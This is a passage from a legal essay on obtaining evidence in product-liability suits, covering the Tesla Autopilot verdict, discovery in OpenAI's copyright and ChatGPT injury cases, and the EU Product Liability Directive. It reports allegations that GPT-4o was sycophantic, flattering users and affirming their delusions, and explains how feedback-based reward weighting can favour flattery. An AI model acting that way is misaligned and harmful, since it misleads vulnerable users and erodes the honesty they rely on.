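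The data was more useful for judging where Tesla should have let drivers use Autopilot. According to Electrek, Moore testified that map data in the computer marked the area as a restricted zone for automatic steering. This is consistent with the undisputed fact that the cruise control already applied a lower speed limit away from highways. If the software could identify the type of road, Tesla could probably have disabled automatic steering there with little engineering work. The change would mainly have inconvenienced drivers who liked using it on such roads.

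### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and, by implication, left most of the blame with McGee. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts total compensatory damages at about $129 million, which makes Tesla's share about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the verdict against the company to about $243 million. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary from the defence side, calls the verdict the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

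The jury had heard about the missing file, and someone familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably influenced the verdict significantly. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) called the data dispute irrelevant and asked for judgment in its favour, a new trial or a smaller award. Bloom denied the motion in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that she found ample evidence for the verdict and no new arguments from Tesla.

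Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* quotes the company's argument that carmakers do not "insure the world against harm" by reckless drivers. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups, says that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It argues that road restrictions, camera monitoring of drivers and braking for hazards outside the lane were not standard then, and that such braking could make cars stop for threats that do not exist. The Chamber also argues that punishing a company for leaving out such features will discourage it from introducing any.

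Tesla's argument from common practice is weaker than it looks, because Florida law judges a design by the scientific and technical knowledge of its time, which can be more advanced than what most companies sell. In *The T.J. Hooper*, for example, reliable radios were available before most tug owners supplied them. General Motors had already shown that it was practical to restrict a driver-assistance system to certain roads. Tesla's causation argument is stronger, because the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot.

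The punitive damages look more vulnerable. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify them. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's compensatory share. That cap would be about $128 million and would reduce the total to roughly $170 million.

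In another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court barred punitive damages in February 2025 because it considered the technology state of the art. Judge Bloom declined to follow that ruling because she had a fuller record, with evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and that other manufacturers had avoided it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending when it was last updated on 9 July.

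The plaintiffs had turned down a confidential settlement that would have kept much of this evidence from the public. Tesla had settled at least four similar cases before trial, and Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported another settlement in September.

### The law on lost evidence

Anyone who can reasonably expect a lawsuit has a duty to preserve relevant evidence, which includes suspending routine deletion. A fatal crash followed by a police request would normally trigger that duty.

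If a party disobeys an order to hand over evidence, Rule 37(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge treat disputed facts as proved or even enter a default judgment, which decides the case without a trial. The plaintiffs asked Bloom for a default judgment or, failing that, a ruling that Autopilot was defective. A judge can impose sanctions that severe only if the party acted wilfully or in bad faith, the violation damaged the other side's case, and nothing milder would be enough. Bloom found that Tesla had only been negligent. The plaintiffs also had the data three months before trial, so the delay had not damaged their case. She ordered Tesla to pay the legal and expert costs of obtaining and testing the snapshot.

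Rule 37(e) governs electronic data that a party has lost for good. As the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida has explained, federal law governs these sanctions even when the claim itself arises under state law. The judge must first find three things:

1. The party should have preserved the data because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable.
2. It lost the data because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it.
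3. Further discovery cannot restore or replace the data.

If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the loss. An adverse inference requires a further finding that the party that lost the data intended to deprive its opponent of it, and even gross carelessness is not enough.

The rule exists because a carelessly lost file might have helped the company that lost it. Smith called the snapshot "amazingly helpful" to Tesla, and parts of it were. But the rule leaves an injured person to bear much of the harm from a company's poor record-keeping, although only the company could have prevented the loss.

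Courts sometimes find intent. In October 2025 a Florida state judge, Michael Robinson, found that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two court orders in a separate fatal-crash suit, as Electrek reported. Some later coverage wrongly attributes that finding to *Benavides*.

### If Tesla had held the only copy

By 2024 the plaintiffs were preparing to go to trial without the snapshot. If the police had scrapped the car's computers, Tesla could have kept saying, perhaps sincerely, that the car had never sent the file, and the plaintiffs would have struggled to prove otherwise. Bloom found no intent to hide the data even after seeing proof of the upload, so an adverse inference would have been very unlikely without that proof. The plaintiffs would still have had McGee's testimony, some video and the comparison with General Motors, but not the video showing what the car detected, and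 probably not the map data.

People harmed by a chatbot usually start from that position, with at most a copy of the conversation. A carmaker learns at once that a lawsuit is likely when a crash sets off the airbags, but a chatbot developer may first hear of an injury months later, after routine deletion has removed the logs. If the developer had no earlier reason to expect a lawsuit, it has not breached a duty to preserve them. The lawsuits against OpenAI have already raised the issue of preserving chat logs.

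A claimant can improve the odds of getting the records by sending an early demand that identifies the account and the time of each conversation. Electrek reports that in *Benavides*, the recovered file name and server path helped the plaintiffs demand the matching server records. A claimant can also question an engineer under oath about what the system records and where, and ask the judge to let an independent specialist run the search. These steps can't bring back deleted data, but under the new EU rules, courts presume a product is defective if its maker fails to disclose evidence as ordered, and the claimant doesn't have to prove intent.

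The data recovery this case depended on may not be possible in future cases. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he could not extract it if the same accident happened today.

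## Training data, test records and chat logs in the lawsuits against OpenAI

The crash data in *Benavides* survived because the police had kept the car's computers. People suing over a chatbot rarely have a backup like that, so they need a judge to order the developer to give them access to its files. The authors and newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement have made the most progress in getting that access. People who blame ChatGPT for deaths and mental breakdowns need different records, and their lawsuits are at a much earlier stage.

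### Searching the training data

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. A dozen such cases came together before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025 (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Their outcome depends on whether training a model on copyrighted work is "fair use", which US law allows without the owner's permission. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide this without a trial, and he had not ruled by mid-November.

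To prove copying, the plaintiffs wanted to search the training data for their own work. OpenAI treats its datasets as trade secrets and would not hand over copies. In a group of authors' suits in California, the two sides agreed in 2024 that experts would inspect the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office on a computer with no internet connection, much as Barr had read Toyota's code in a guarded room. For the New York Times and the Daily News, OpenAI set up two virtual machines (separate workspaces on a larger server), where the newspapers' experts ran their own search programs.

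This search looks for distinctive runs of words from an article. When the program finds a match, the expert notes the file and folder, because these show which dataset contained the article and therefore which models may have been trained on it.

On 14 November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours on the searches in the first weeks of that month. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or the original file names. The plaintiffs said that without these they could no longer tell where their articles had been used, and that they had to redo a week's work. OpenAI answered that a settings change the plaintiffs had requested caused the problem, and that no files were lost.

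The plaintiffs said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. They argued that OpenAI knew its own datasets best and should search them itself. The incident appears to have ended without a penalty. A judge who orders a similar inspection could require an encrypted daily backup of the experts' work, which would cost very little.

In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI deleted two collections of books from its stored training data that the plaintiffs say came from a pirate library. If it did so because it feared a lawsuit, that would suggest it knew the copying was legally risky. OpenAI argued that its lawyers' discussions of the deletion were privileged, meaning confidential between lawyer and client. In November 2025 a magistrate judge, who handles pre-trial disputes for the trial judge, ordered the company's in-house lawyers to share internal communications, according to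 Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*. Law360 also lists a later ruling that largely rejected the plaintiffs' requests to expand discovery.

### Preserving and sampling conversations

The news organisations also wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles for its users. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. The plaintiffs argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

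OpenAI objected that the order made it break its privacy promises to users and would take a lot of engineering work. Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended by agreement that September, except for some accounts the news organisations had singled out.

The news organisations suing OpenAI had to negotiate for access to the preserved logs. OpenAI had tens of billions of conversations, and the plaintiffs first asked for a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024, and the plaintiffs accepted. In autumn 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. It said that 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case and that handing over the whole sample would expose strangers' private conversations.

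OpenAI said about 2,000 of the 20 million conversations were relevant. Those 2,000 could show that copying happens, but an expert would need the whole sample to measure how often it happens or to learn what else people use ChatGPT for. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million under a protective order, after removing names and other identifying details. She refused to reconsider in December. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, finding that a judge does not have to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, describes the dispute as possibly the first significant test of whether litigants can obtain an AI system's logs.

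Wang's reasoning should help people suing over injuries, because they also need to show how often something happens. P, the probability of harm in Hand's formula, is a rate, so it can't be calculated if the developer hands over only the bad conversations. This sample would be of little use to them, though, because it ends in November 2024, months before most of the harms they describe. De-identification may also remove a user's age, which matters if the claim is that a design was unsafe for children.

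The parties also dispute expert witnesses. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks the litigation, OpenAI asked the court to strike a paper by Tuhin Chakrabarty, a professor who argues that generative AI floods the market for books. OpenAI pointed to his online CV, which allegedly disclosed $100,000 in funding from a law firm representing the plaintiffs. The dispute shows how hard it is to find a specialist both sides will accept as independent, though such funding wouldn't make the paper wrong.

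### The injury suits in San Francisco

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Seven more suits followed on 6 November. Fortune (2025) reported that these suits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. A sycophantic model flatters its users and agrees with them too readily.

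On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to combine twelve cases in a coordinated proceeding, which puts similar lawsuits before one judge for shared discovery and rulings. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding, called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, put the number of suits at about two dozen in late July, when plaintiffs' lawyers told Schulman to expect 50 or more. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, and its co-counsel filed four more in October. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three of these and said it expected those three to join the proceeding.

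In their petition, the plaintiffs attacked five features of ChatGPT:

- a persistent memory that accumulates intimate details about the user
- human-like mannerisms that suggest empathy
- sycophancy that mirrors and affirms the user's emotions
- a tendency to keep the conversation going
- constant availability, which can displace human company

As with the confirmation step in Heyneman's case, a claimant can describe a version of ChatGPT without most of these features. A version without sycophancy is harder to describe, because sycophancy comes from training and no single setting removes it.

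The Raines also rely on OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm twice in the year before Adam's death. Earlier guidelines told the model to refuse to discuss the subject, but the Raines say later ones told it to stay in the conversation. They can make this allegation from the published guidelines without discovery, but they need OpenAI's internal files to show why the company made the changes and what its tests had found.

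According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the Raines also say OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material. This comparison is a clever argument for an alternative design because it takes the safer design from OpenAI's own product. But a request for song lyrics is much easier to recognise than a teenager's worsening state of mind over several months, and ending a conversation abruptly could leave a distressed person worse off. OpenAI's measurements of missed cases and false alarms would help a court decide how far the comparison holds.

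### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its answer to the lawsuit, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that he had told ChatGPT about years of earlier suicidal thoughts and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI has also argued that he broke its terms of use. The Raines say OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Both figures may be accurate. A jury would want to see what ChatGPT wrote before and after each referral, and to know whether anyone at OpenAI had tested how well referrals worked in long conversations.

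A second defence, that ChatGPT is a service and product liability law covers only products, would end the strict product liability claims without any inquiry into the design. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings. The plaintiffs could still sue for negligence.

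AI companies may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people post. The law seems a poor fit for text that a company's own model wrote. The plaintiffs also target design features, an approach that helped similar claims over Instagram and YouTube reach trial.

The National Law Review article objects that the usual search for an alternative design may not suit a language model, because nobody can trace a particular answer to particular code. But the plaintiffs mainly complain about a general tendency, such as endorsing delusions, which a developer can measure and compare between versions.

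### Discovery so far

Murphy's February order paused the cases until a trial judge took over. Until then, lawyers could not file discovery motions but still had to discuss requests already under way. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Schulman approved a plaintiffs' team of four lead lawyers, one liaison and a six-member steering committee. He warned them to avoid duplicated effort and delay. This team will request OpenAI's files, but neither order decides which ones the company must produce.

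The lawyers estimated in the petition that preparing just the first eight cases would require terabytes of records and sworn interviews with at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will ask for safety evaluations, product plans and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Coordinating the cases makes this work affordable because one set of requests and interviews can serve every family.

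Some claimants do not have the full chat logs. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, after hundreds of hours with ChatGPT. Her estate sued in California, and Fortune (2025) reported the estate's complaint that OpenAI had refused to hand over the full chat history. In another California case, a woman suing as Jane Doe says that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a former partner who stalked her. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) asked for expedited discovery, and eWeek's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* reports that she also wanted the court to make OpenAI preserve his complete logs.

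The copyright preservation order was in force when Soelberg died, so it may have saved chats that other users or their families deleted that summer, including some that matter to the injury suits. But OpenAI kept those logs for the copyright case, so an injured person would need a separate order to see them.

### What *Garcia* decided

The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in a case against another company, Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the app.

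The defendants asked the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case. In deciding such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and considers only whether they would justify a remedy. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The company also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gave users a right to receive the chatbot's output. Conway held that the company could raise its users' rights, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech.

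In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. No jury considered whether the app was defective, and no expert testified publicly about how the company had trained its models. Lawyers can cite *Garcia* to help a design claim survive a motion to dismiss, but not as an example of how to prove such a claim. The ruling also doesn't bind California courts.

### Federal and state suits

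Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case in favour of the state proceeding, which already included the suit over his mother's death. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he reasoned that a duty to warn depends on which risks a company knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about suicide and about violence towards others. This distinction also affects discovery, because a request limited to self-harm tests would not cover a test of whether the model encouraged paranoia about relatives.

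Two groups of cases concern mass shootings. In April 2026, families from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia filed seven suits in the same federal court. Michigan Public (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities. The most important records in these suits concern what OpenAI's staff decided after the flag. In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

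On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix say in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also object to sycophancy and the collection of children's data, and Iowa adds a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

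A state that sues OpenAI over misleading claims can avoid part of the problem of judging a design. It has to compare what OpenAI told the public with what the company knew, so it may not need to show that a better model was possible. The comparison still depends on OpenAI's internal evaluations. State attorneys general can often demand documents before they sue, which private claimants cannot do. Nine states are now pursuing similar records in nine courts.

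No court has yet decided whether GPT-4o had a design defect, whether OpenAI was negligent in releasing it, or whether it caused any of these deaths. No appeals court has settled whether a chatbot is a product or whether the First Amendment protects its output.

### Testing whether a model was too agreeable

The sycophancy claim shows what a discovery request would have to cover, because OpenAI has already said publicly that some of the evidence exists. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more flattering, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. In a post that May, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no launch test specifically for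 sycophancy, and it released the update because its other tests and a trial with users looked good.

An expert for the plaintiffs could use that account to ask for specific records:

| Record | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Version history, with the standing instructions for each version | Which model a particular person was using on a particular day | Instructions and filters may have changed without a new version name |
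| Reward data, scoring models and settings | Whether training favoured agreement over accuracy | Ratings can contain users' private messages, and some may be gone |
| Evaluations before launch | Whether anyone measured sycophancy, and what testers reported | A missing test does not show what its result would have been |
| Rejected versions | That a less agreeable model was available, and what it did worse | The company may have rejected it for good reasons |
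| Launch approvals | Who knew of the warnings, and why they went ahead | Important conversations may have been spoken |

The version history comes first because OpenAI's admission about the flattering update is not direct evidence about the model that either Adam Raine or Soelberg was using when he died. Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, and Soelberg died months after OpenAI withdrew it. The plaintiffs would have to show that earlier and later versions had a similar fault.

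The reward data could show where such a fault came from. In this stage of training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, scoring programs rate them, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the total reward is the main score plus *w* times the thumbs-up score, where *w* is a number that the company chooses. A user describes a far-fetched belief. An honest answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.3 on thumbs-up, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.7. Their totals are

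honest: 0.8 + 0.3*w*  
flattering: 0.6 + 0.7*w*

The honest and flattering answers score equally when *w* is 0.5. Below that, training favours the honest answer, and above it the flattering one. An expert with the scoring programs and the value of *w* could repeat this comparison on thousands of pairs of answers without retraining the model. If the flattering answer usually scored higher, the plaintiffs would have good evidence that training pushed the model toward flattery. A memo showing that an engineer had proposed a lower *w* would help them even more, because changing one setting takes little work, though it might make users like the product less.

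OpenAI would probably object that these records are trade secrets, that users' ratings are private and that the request is too broad. The copyright rulings suggest an answer to each objection. The expert could work on a machine OpenAI controls, the company could remove identifying details, and the request could cover only the versions the plaintiffs used.

### Why an outsider may be unable to repeat the training

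The most direct test would be to retrain GPT-4o with a lower *w* and see whether the sycophancy went away. An outsider would need the model as it stood before that stage, the original prompts and ratings, OpenAI's training software and many specialised chips. Some of the ratings may be lost to routine deletion.

Even with complete records, the expert could not replay the old run with one number changed, because the model learns from answers that it writes during training. A different reward changes the model slightly after the first few steps, so it writes different answers, which receive different scores and change it further. The original logs contain none of those new answers. Two runs with identical settings can also differ by chance, so the expert might need several runs of each kind to be sure that *w* made the difference. Only the developer is likely to have the equipment for these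 runs, and a judge may consider them too expensive to order.

Testing the preserved model is much cheaper. An expert could take a plaintiff's real conversation, stop it just before a troubling reply, and have the same version of the model generate 1,000 new replies from that point. The expert would then repeat the test with memory switched off, and again with a rejected version of the model. Reviewers who did not know which setup produced each reply would judge whether it endorsed the user's false belief.

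Suppose the original setup endorsed the belief 420 times in 1,000 and the version without memory did so 180 times. That difference of 24 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4, would be strong evidence that memory made such replies more likely at that point in the conversation. If OpenAI had built and rejected a version that also endorsed the belief 18% of the time and was nearly as useful for ordinary tasks, the plaintiffs would have a reasonable alternative design.

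The method keeps the user's earlier messages fixed, but a person who had received more honest replies in January might have written something quite different in March. The experiment therefore measures the effect on one reply and provides little evidence of whether the person would have survived. A jury would have to judge that from the full chat history, medical evidence and witnesses who knew the person.

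The test also depends on OpenAI still having the right model. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the plaintiffs cannot recreate these conversations from an ordinary account. They need a court order to preserve the weights, standing instructions, memory system and safety filters of each relevant version, because the same weights can behave differently without the other parts. Storing these files costs little. If OpenAI refuses to give an expert access to the weights, a judge could have the expert submit sealed test questions. OpenAI would run them while a neutral specialist checks that it has loaded the right version.

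## Ordered disclosure and presumed defects under the EU Product Liability Directive

American discovery rules let the plaintiffs suing OpenAI seek its records, though they have had to fight for them one request at a time. Most courts in continental Europe offer much narrower rights to see an opponent's files. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) widens these rights for people injured by defective products. Once a claim is plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, so no court has applied them yet. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national progress, reports that the EU corrected this date from the published text, which had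 put it one day later.

### Who can claim, and for what

Under the directive, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The 1985 directive it replaces had the same rule, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a service would probably fail in Europe.

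A developer might still argue that a chatbot's answer is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Software is different because the directive holds a manufacturer responsible for how its product behaves, including behaviour the product learns after release. A claimant would still be wise to challenge the design that produced an answer rather than the answer alone, as Megan Garcia did in Florida.

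Only people can claim, not companies, although heirs, insurers and groups representing several victims may sue on their behalf. They can recover losses from:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property other than the product itself, unless the owner used that property only for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for work

The directive does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. It would not have helped Heyneman, whose AI agent committed him to a sponsorship in Davos, because he lost only money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), businesses that sell agents under their own brand are liable without fault if an agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money.

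A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test. Claimants do not have to show a reasonable alternative design, and the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect. Courts must consider foreseeable carelessness by users, including children, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

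The 1985 rules still govern products already on the market, but a product substantially modified by an update counts as new from the day of the change. AI developers update their systems often, so some early disputes will probably concern which version a claimant used and whether an update had changed the risk enough for the new rules to apply.

### How a claimant gets the evidence

CMS, another law firm, reports that many people who answered the EU's public consultation saw the burden of proof as an obstacle to claims. Article 9 of the directive deals with access to evidence, and works like this:

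1. The claimant starts a lawsuit and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The claimant asks for disclosure, and the court orders the defendant to hand over relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal".
3. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It must weigh the interests of everyone affected, including outsiders such as other users, and should refuse unfocused searches.
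4. If the evidence contains trade secrets, the court can restrict who sees the documents, limit who attends hearings or release edited copies. Secrecy is a reason for these protections, but it does not automatically defeat the request.
5. The court can require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate.

The fifth step could matter most for AI. Under the directive's recitals (its introductory paragraphs), disclosure can include new documents that the defendant creates by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A claimant could therefore ask for a table of every test for a particular failure, arranged by model version, instead of a folder of raw logs.

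A developer can also obtain the claimant's relevant records if it shows that it needs evidence for its defence. These records might include medical files and conversations with other chatbots.

The directive leaves several questions to national law, including how specific a request must be, whether third parties must disclose anything and what penalties follow a refusal. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) describes two drafts that differ on the fifth step. Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order a party to compile new documents. Finland's lets courts decide only how a party presents existing evidence, and it rules out enforcement by fines or bailiffs. Under the Finnish draft, a claimant might receive the raw logs and have to pay someone to compile the table from them.

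European claimants may see more of a company's internal legal advice than American ones. Reed Smith warns companies that advice from in-house lawyers is not privileged in many member states. Authors suing OpenAI have spent months arguing over messages involving its in-house lawyers.

### When a court presumes a defect

Article 10 ordinarily requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but it lists situations in which the court must presume a defect. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, though the directive does not say what evidence is enough.

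| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | How the maker might answer |
|---|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | Defect | Produce the evidence, show it never had it, or prove by other means that the product was safe |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Show that it complied, or that the rule did not apply or addressed a different risk |
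| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | Defect | Show that someone had tampered with the product, or that the use was not foreseeable |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Dispute the difficulty or the likelihood, or prove that the product was safe or something else caused the harm |

A separate presumption lets the court presume that a defect caused the damage if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. The maker can rebut this with evidence of another cause. Courts are to decide what is typical mainly from similar cases, and there may be few of these for new kinds of AI harm.

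The European presumption of a defect when a defendant fails to disclose evidence is much stricter than the American rule on lost electronic data, because an honest mistake can trigger it. If a European court had ordered Tesla to disclose the collision snapshot in *Benavides*, the court could have presumed a defect once it learned that Tesla had held the snapshot all along, even though the American judge found only negligence.

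The claimant still has to convince the court that the evidence exists, and in *Benavides* that proof came from the car's computer. Evidence that a company deleted before anyone complained may no longer be "at its disposal", and the directive creates no general duty to keep records. The presumption that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules partly fills this gap, because it covers products that lack logging equipment required by law. The EU AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, but general-purpose chatbots are usually outside that class, and lawmakers have delayed a core part of the Act.

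The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, like the soda bottles in the early American cases. A household robot that drives through a glass door would probably qualify. A chatbot that gradually encourages a delusion would be harder to classify as an obvious malfunction, since each reply may look like ordinary conversation.

Many AI claims will therefore depend on the last row of the table. The directive's recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and explaining an AI system's inner workings as an example of a difficult causal link. Claimants have to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but they do not have to prove that difficulty or explain which features of the system cause it, so they do not need an expert for this step.

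Claimants must still show that a defect or causal link is "likely", which the directive does not define. According to the recitals, national standards of proof often require a high degree of probability, and "likely" is easier to meet than that. It is unclear how much it helps claimants in Ireland, where civil claimants already need to show only that something is more likely than not. National wording also varies. According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), claimants in Hungary must demonstrate the defect or causal link "plausibly", which sounds easier. Reed Smith says that Finland and Sweden proposed softer wording than "excessive difficulties" and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows it.

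### A claim against a health assistant

Suppose that in 2027 a man in Hamburg takes a blood thinner and tells an AI health assistant about it. Three weeks later he asks the assistant whether he can take ibuprofen for his back. The assistant has stored the name of his medicine but says yes without checking it. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on blood thinners, and he ends up in hospital with a bleeding stomach. The developer released the assistant that spring, so the new rules apply, and they cover bodily injury.

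To make his claim plausible, he can submit the conversation, the hospital's letter and the leaflet from the ibuprofen packet, which warns against the combination. He probably doesn't need an AI expert for this, but one would help him draft the disclosure request, because whoever drafts it has to know that companies keep evaluations by version and may file a test of the memory feature separately from a test of medical advice.

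If the developer refuses to comply with the order, the court presumes a defect and the man can move on to proving causation. Suppose the developer complies and the court makes it summarise its tests. According to the summary, the assistant overlooked a dangerous combination in 240 of 12,000 test conversations, or 2%. The developer argues that no adviser is perfect and that the public cannot expect a lower rate.

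An expert who asks how the company built the test might find this:

| Where the user mentioned the first medicine | Tests | Dangerous combinations missed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same conversation | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% |
| In an earlier conversation | 3,000 | 222 | 7.4% |
| Total | 12,000 | 240 | 2.0% |

The man mentioned his medicine in an earlier conversation, so the relevant failure rate is 7.4%, nearly four times the average. The average was accurate, but a judge who read only the summary would probably miss this difference, however clearly the company had written it.

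With that figure, he could argue directly that the assistant is less safe than the public may expect. Or he could argue that full proof would require explaining why the model ignores its stored notes, and that the test results at least make a defect likely. He might not need either argument. Some software that gives medical advice counts as a medical device under EU law. If the assistant does, and the developer skipped a mandatory safety check meant to prevent such injuries, the court would presume a defect.

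Bleeding is a typical result of combining the two drugs, so the court would probably presume causation as well. The developer could rebut this with a pharmacy receipt showing that the man had started taking ibuprofen a week before he asked the chatbot. He would then need a medical expert to say whether the later doses caused the bleeding. In a suicide case, the presumption would be weaker from the start, because suicide usually has several causes and few earlier cases connect it to a chatbot's design.

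The directive does not provide for an independent expert or for anyone to pay one. In Germany, the judge usually appoints the expert and asks the party who needs the evidence to advance the cost. That party can recover the money if they win, but they have to raise it first.

### California's rule for makers

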